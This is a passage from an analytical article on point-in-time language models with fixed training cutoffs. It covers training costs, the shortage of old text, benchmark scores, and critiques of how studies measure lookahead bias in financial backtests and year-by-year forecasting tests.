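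Meta originally trained the largest of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 15 trillion tokens, 2,500 times as many as the small selection. By the $6ND$ rule, the small update takes $2.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. One H100 running at 25 per cent of its top speed would take about 320 hours to do this, which would cost $500 to $1,000.

An update this small gives a model patchy knowledge of the new period. OLMo2-7B, which improved most, changed its answers from wrong to right on 25 per cent of the true-or-false questions about events after its old cutoff, but from right to wrong on 13 per cent. The models that had trained on the most text for their size generally learned least, and Llama-3.2-1B got slightly worse.

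Some of the improvement may not come from knowledge of the new events. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last training crawl, and five of the six models improved on these too, by 0.028 on average. More recent background knowledge or extra training on good text could explain this.

Continual pretraining can move a model's cutoff forward but not back. A developer can update a model with a 2023 cutoff to 2024 and then to 2025. Training the same model on text from 2010 would not give it a 2010 cutoff, because its parameters already contain what it learned from later text, and continual pretraining does not remove it.

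Models do not forget enough during updates to solve this problem. When Li and colleagues updated their model without replay, its perplexity on older pages was about 9 per cent higher than that of a model retrained on everything. That is a serious loss for a chatbot, but the model still retains a great deal of information about the older period. In Öncel and colleagues' experiment, most models got better on events from before the old cutoff, probably because earlier crawls had already visited 60 to 70 per cent of the addresses in a new crawl. A series that starts in 2013 therefore needs a first model trained from scratch on text from 2013 or earlier, and every later model can build on that one.

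### The shortage of early text

Training a date-ordered series of models at Grok 4's scale would cost about as much as training Grok 4 once, if enough dated text existed. Merchant and Levy doubt that there is enough, because leading models train on trillions of tokens and much of that text is recent.

The 114 crawls that Li and colleagues collected give a rough idea of the limit. They contain 29 trillion tokens of English text after basic filtering, with 100 to 500 billion in each crawl. If the crawls were equally large and evenly spaced, the running total would reach the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama-3.1-8B only around the start of 2019. The amount of unique text is smaller, because Li and colleagues removed duplicates within each month but not between months.

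Training at Grok 4's scale requires even more text. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, $D = 20N$, so training takes $120N^2$ operations. Setting this equal to $5 \times 10^{26}$ gives a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 41 trillion tokens, more than the whole collection up to July 2024. If half the computation went to post-training, pretraining would still need 29 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them, and would need even more text for the same amount of computation.

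Suppose a developer managed to collect a trillion tokens for a 2013 cutoff, as much text as two to ten of these crawls. By the same rule, that suits a model of 50 billion parameters, and training it would take $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The developer could spend more by repeating the text or enlarging the model, but each extra dollar would improve the model less than it would with new text.

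Developers of current models can also add text written by other models to their training data, but in a point-in-time series, the model that writes the text would need the same cutoff as the model being trained, or an earlier one. Digitised books and newspapers would add some old text, but not on this scale. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens for their 1913 model, which is enough for about 2.7 billion parameters by the same rule. Training a model of that size on those tokens once would take about as much computation as training a single DatedGPT model, and would cost $3,000 to $6,000 at the same prices.

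## What point-in-time models have shown, and how far the results carry

Because of these costs, almost everything known about point-in-time models comes from small ones. Developers have compared them with ordinary models on general tests, and finance researchers have used them to measure how much of a backtest's profit comes from lookahead bias.

### Ability on general tests

Kelly and colleagues conclude that a developer must give up "very little" performance to eliminate lookahead bias. They compared the 2024 versions of PIT-4B and ChronoGPT with ordinary models from Google (Gemma) and Meta (LLaMA) on seven tests, without giving any model worked examples. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

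| Test | ChronoGPT | PIT-4B | Gemma-3-1B | LLaMA-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.4 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 66.5 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 43.9 | 72.2 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| WinoGrande (filling a blank) | 54.9 | 64.2 | 58.9 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 52.5 | 54.4 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 81.8 |
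| ARC-challenge (harder science) | 29.5 | 35.1 | 38.3 | 44.3 | 54.9 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 34.8 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 43.0 |
| Average | 48.9 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 66.1 | 69.2 |

"Very little" is fair for PIQA but not for ARC-easy, where PIT-4B scores 27 points below a Gemma model of the same size. Its average score matches that of the Gemma model a quarter of its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25 per cent, *DatedGPT* reports scores of 23 to 26 per cent for its own models and for ChronoGPT and PIT-4B. Ordinary models with 1 to 2 billion parameters did little better, so the low scores are mostly due to the models' small size, but they are still a serious limitation for anyone who wants to test forecasting.

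Kelly and colleagues think the remaining gap is largely due to scale. Their smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens of training, averaged 53.8. PIT-4B used about 16 times as much computation and averaged 4.3 points higher. If that rate continued, PIT-4B would need over a thousand times as much computation to match Gemma-3-4B. Two models are too few for a reliable extrapolation, but this one suggests that something besides scale is involved. The choice of training text is a good candidate. DatedGPT was trained on educational pages instead of general ones, with about a thirtieth of PIT-4B's computation, and its instruction-tuned 2024 model scored 52.0 and 34.7 on the two ARC tests, almost the same as PIT-4B.

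The table also doesn't measure how much an earlier cutoff lowers a model's scores. The 2024 version of PIT-4B trained on newer text than LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, so its cutoff can't explain why it scores lower. A better comparison is between early and late models in the same series. When He et al. tested ChronoBERT on GLUE, a set of eight language tasks, the 1999 model scored 84.7 and the 2024 model scored 85.5. Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than fifty times larger, scored 86.3. The gap between the first and last DatedGPT models was also small, at 2.4 points. The instruction-tuned ChronoGPT models show a larger difference. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, the 1999 version won 12.6 per cent of comparisons with a small Qwen chat model, and the 2024 version won 16.8 per cent.

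An early cutoff does little harm to a small model, and Kelly and colleagues are right that the cutoff date is not the main handicap. Their remedy is more scale, but this has limited use for early cutoffs because there is too little old text to train on.

### The lookahead premium in share returns

*DatedGPT* contains the most direct attempt to measure how much later training adds to a backtest. The team took 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024, each about one company on one day, and asked a model whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the share price. They coded the answers as 1, −1 and 0. For every headline they got one answer from the previous year's model, which could not have seen what happened next, and another from the 2024 model, whose training covered nearly the whole period. Call these the clean signal $s^f$ and the later signal $s^b$. They then fitted the next day's return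 $r$ to

$$r = \beta_1 s^f + \beta_2\,(s^b - s^f) + \text{company and date effects} + \text{error}.$$

A positive $\beta_2$ means the later model's answers help predict returns even when the clean model's answers are known. The team multiplies $\beta_2$ by the standard deviation of the difference and calls the result the lookahead premium. For the instruction-tuned DatedGPT models it was 26.4 basis points, or 0.264 per cent, with a $t$-statistic of 10.65.

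They also simulated a portfolio that each day bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news. They report its annualized Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. A higher ratio means more profit for the same risk. In the table, "effect" is the change in the next day's return, in basis points, when a signal rises by one standard deviation.

| Models | Effect, clean | Effect, 2024 model | Sharpe, clean | Sharpe, 2024 model | Premium |
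|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 | 26.4 |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 7.7 |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 | 40.1 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 | 12.2 |
| ChronoGPT, instruction-tuned | 5.8 | not significant | 0.59 | 1.22 | not significant |

Replacing the clean models with the 2024 model raised the effect from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points, a gain of 4.7. The first row therefore doesn't show that lookahead nearly doubles the predictive power of the headlines.

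The premium is so much larger because the regression rewards any second opinion, whether or not the second model has seen the future. Suppose each headline moves a share up or down by 1 per cent, and two clean models each read 80 per cent of headlines correctly, with unrelated mistakes. Either model alone has an effect of 60 basis points. A headline that both models call good is more likely to be good than one that only the first calls good, so the second model's answers still help. Their answers have a correlation of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, which gives

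$$\beta_2 = \frac{0.6}{1 + 0.36} = 0.44, \qquad \text{standard deviation of } (s^b - s^f) = \sqrt{2(1-0.36)} = 1.13.$$

The "premium" is $0.44 \times 1.13 = 0.50$ per cent, or 50 basis points, although neither model was trained on data from the future and neither is better than the other. Models from the same series probably share many of their mistakes, which would reduce this figure but not to zero. The high $t$-statistic doesn't rule this explanation out, because it shows only that the second model's prediction is useful. To isolate lookahead, the team could have run the same regression on two models trained only on text from before each headline, for instance those from one and two years earlier, and subtracted that premium from the one they found.

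In the direct comparison, the 2024 model did better in all five rows with a Sharpe ratio, which is some evidence of an advantage. But a Sharpe ratio measured over 11 years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{11} = 0.3$. The standard error of a difference may be smaller, since both portfolios trade on the same headlines. Even so, PIT-4B's rise from 3.37 to 3.52 could easily be chance, and DatedGPT's rise of 0.45 is not overwhelming evidence either.

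The 2024 model might also be better because later web pages make better training text. *DatedGPT* replies that PIT-4B's clean checkpoints performed steadily after 2014 and that every DatedGPT model trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. The equal token counts rule out a difference in the quantity of text but not in its quality, and the instruction-tuned models' HellaSwag scores rose from 47.4 for the 2013 cutoff to 53.6 for 2024. Comparing all twelve models could settle this. If memory is responsible, scores on the 2016 headlines should jump between the 2015 and 2016 models and change little afterwards. If better text is responsible, scores should rise gradually, with no jump at 2016.

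ChronoGPT's lack of a premium is weak evidence in the other direction. Its estimate of $\beta_2$ was 0.17 percentage points, which is not far below the 0.24 for instruction-tuned PIT-4B, and it was about half as precise. The clean ChronoGPT models were also poor at the task, so memory had little predictive power to add to.

### Studies that found little bias

He and colleagues asked a similar question and reached a different conclusion. Using news from 2008 to July 2023, they converted each day's headlines about a company into an embedding, rather than asking a model for an opinion. They then predicted the next day's return from the embedding with a regression fitted only on earlier months. Finally, they bought the tenth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sold short the tenth with the lowest.

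The Sharpe ratio was 4.80 with embeddings from the previous year's ChronoBERT model and 4.90 with those from Llama 3.1 8B, whose training covered the whole period. The difference was not significant, and He et al. conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this application. They acknowledge that the regression may have made up for weaknesses in either model, so similar results from such different models can't rule out bias. But their results do show that the task requires little knowledge of the period, since StoriesLM, trained on newspapers up to 1963, still had a Sharpe ratio of 3.42.

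They also tested each yearly ChronoBERT model on the whole period, and later models did not consistently do better. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* found the same when the models themselves judged the headlines. This is better evidence than the comparison with Llama because these models share a design, but it applies only to models small enough to have memorized very little.

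Kelly and colleagues even found a premium of the wrong sign. They built monthly portfolios from news embeddings for January 2014 to May 2020, once with each year's clean checkpoint and once with the final one. Portfolios from the clean, instruction-tuned PIT-4B earned 11 to 12 per cent a year more than their exposure to the final checkpoint's portfolios could explain. The base model showed no clear difference. They suggest that training on later text changes the embeddings without making them better for predicting returns. Seventy-seven months is a short period for such a comparison, but the same models showed a premium of 40.1 basis points in *DatedGPT*'s regression, so the result depends at least as much on the method as on the model.

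The disagreement therefore comes partly from the regression in *DatedGPT* and partly from the task. A model needs little memory of later events to recognize that a company beating its profit forecast is good news. Few later articles describe how a small company's shares moved on one day, and in the experiments with planted answers, a single mention had almost no effect. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) supports this with larger models. The correlation between DeepSeek's sentiment scores and share returns around company announcements was 0.17 before its training cutoff and 0.27 after it, when memory should have stopped helping. The correlations for five other models, whose cutoffs fell outside the sample, rose by the same amount over the same months. Qwen's correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.18, also in line with the others.

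Model size may matter too, but these studies don't show how. The premium was larger for PIT-4B than for DatedGPT among base models and smaller among instruction-tuned ones.

The finding of modest bias applies to short-term reactions to news. It should not reassure someone who asks a model about next year's risks or the winner of an election. Llama-2 mentioned Covid in forecasts that were meant to use only what was known in 2019, and GPT-4o could recite years of economic figures.

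### Two uses for a small clean model

A backtest of PIT-4B measures only that model, but most people want to know about the latest Claude or GPT model. By Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took about 20,000 times as much computation to train as PIT-4B. Nobody knows how to convert results between models with such different amounts of training computation.

The conversion could fail in several ways. Larger models generally memorise more, so a small lookahead premium at 4 billion parameters doesn't imply a small one in frontier models. A tester also can't estimate how much a model has memorised from its size alone. In the FinCAD experiments, Li and colleagues used a correction that was larger for models that had memorised more. It averaged 0.23 for Phi-4-14B and 1.06 for Qwen2.5-14B, which has the same number of parameters.

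Size may also affect how quickly a model goes out of date. In the web-crawl experiments, Li and colleagues trained their seven from-scratch models at two sizes on the same amounts of text. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity on pages from after the cutoff was 16.6 per cent higher than that of a fully up-to-date model. At 3 billion, it was 17.7 per cent higher. The difference is small, but it was in the same direction on news and Wikipedia pages. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) reports a stronger pattern in trading. The largest ordinary models did worse than smaller ones in a second test period, whereas a family of point-in-time models improved with size. It attributes this to large models relying on remembered prices after the market had changed. That may be right, but two periods of market returns are weak evidence for a general rule about size.

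A small clean model still gives a lower bound on what could be predicted from the text of the time. If it can predict something, that text contained the necessary information, even if nobody could have built the model then. A better clean model should be able to predict it too. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* uses ChronoGPT in this way. On financial headlines from 2007 to 2023, a portfolio based each year on the previous year's model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 for Qwen-1.5-1.8B and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper infers that at least 54 to 62 per cent of the larger models' apparent skill survives without leakage, and attributes the rest to a mix of lookahead bias and differences in ability.

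The percentages are less reliable than the idea behind them. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.38 in the same test, so by the same arithmetic 250 per cent of its skill survives. In *DatedGPT*'s portfolios, with other headlines and a slightly different prompt, the same model scored 3.60. Because the bound varies this much between setups, it is best taken as evidence that some of the predictability is real. A small clean model's failure doesn't settle whether the predictability is real, because the evidence may have been missing at the time or the model may have been too weak to use it.

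The second use is to audit another model by comparing it with a reference model that has no training data from the test period. An old model can serve as the reference without special training. In *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings*, a study of American healthcare shares at the investment firm RA Capital, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2, from 2019. They had GPT-2 and current models rate identical texts, and checked whether the current models' ratings predicted returns better before their training cutoffs than after. They also compared two models trained too early for their data to include the outcomes, a kind of control missing from *DatedGPT*'s regression.

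For returns over one and three months, the current models had almost no advantage before their cutoffs, and that small advantage did not shrink afterwards. The result for twelve-month returns was inconclusive. A few years of monthly rankings contain only a handful of separate twelve-month periods, so the study had little chance of settling the question. This is unfortunate because later articles are most likely to discuss a year's winners and losers.

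A reference model doesn't need to be as good as the one under audit, but it must go out of date at the same rate, as Zhang and Stadie showed for their control models. A 2019 model may not meet that condition when given 2024 news about drugs and companies that weren't in its training data. A point-in-time series helps because the tester can choose the cutoff, and can first compare two models in the series to measure the gap between them when neither was trained on the outcomes.

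### Has anyone run the year-by-year test?

For predicting text, yes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web collections, the longest running from 2013 to 2025, and tested each model on every year. If $L(s,t)$ is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on text from year $t$ of a model trained on year $s$, they report

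$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t).$$

Subtracting $L(t,t)$, the loss of the model trained on the test year itself, removes the effect of some years' text being harder to predict. The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew steadily as the gap between training and test years widened. It was larger when an older model was tested on newer text than when a newer model was tested on older text. By the $6ND$ rule, and at 20 tokens per parameter, training all 35 or so models together took less computation than training one DatedGPT model.

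Some of the change comes from the collections rather than the world. In 2017 Common Crawl began visiting many more sites, and all three collections shifted sharply that year. Each model was also trained on only one year of text, whereas a forecaster would also have had text from earlier years.

Thomas and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a rolling backtest. At each cutoff, they trained one model on all the text so far and another on only the last five years, then tried to pick the one that would better predict the following year's text. Choosing the model that had done better in the latest year was right 97 per cent of the time. On general web text, choosing by five-year-old results was right only 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. A comparison can therefore go out of date within a few years, even between models of the same size and design, which is a reason to run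 the test every year rather than rely on one good period.

No published study seems to have given a yearly series of models a large set of dated questions about events, collected their probabilities and reported how the scores change from one year to the next. The studies of share returns roll forward a year at a time, but they pool the years into one Sharpe ratio, and returns are so noisy that a single year's result is not very informative. Arunkumar and colleagues compared successive checkpoints on economic growth, but had too few quarters of data to learn anything.

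Such a test would need a grid like that of Thomas and colleagues, but with outcomes in place of text. Every model would forecast events from each year after its cutoff, so that the tester could compare models the same number of years past their cutoffs. The models would need the same design and the same amount of training, which favours separate runs like DatedGPT's over checkpoints from a single run. The questions should have been written before the outcomes were known, and should cover a similar mix of subjects each year. Scoring each model against the market price or crowd forecast of the time would keep a model from looking worse just because the events of a given year were hard to predict.

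The tester would also need hundreds of questions per year and as many years as possible. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) warns that most datasets offer only coarse points in time, such as years, and too few of them to extrapolate from. Perplexity reduces the need for more questions because every word counts as a test item. Li and colleagues used it in their web-crawl experiments after finding accuracy-based versions too noisy, and a forecasting test would face the same difficulty. To draw conclusions about leading models, the tester would have to repeat the whole exercise with models of several sizes and see whether the results changed smoothly enough to extrapolate to larger ones.

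The more basic obstacle is that models which can't beat guessing on MMLU may do no better than answering 0.5 to every forecasting question. We could learn nothing about temporal generalisation from twelve scores of about 0.25. Talkie-1930 is larger than the models in these yearly series, but Luo and colleagues tested it with only one cutoff, so their results can't show how performance changes from year to year.
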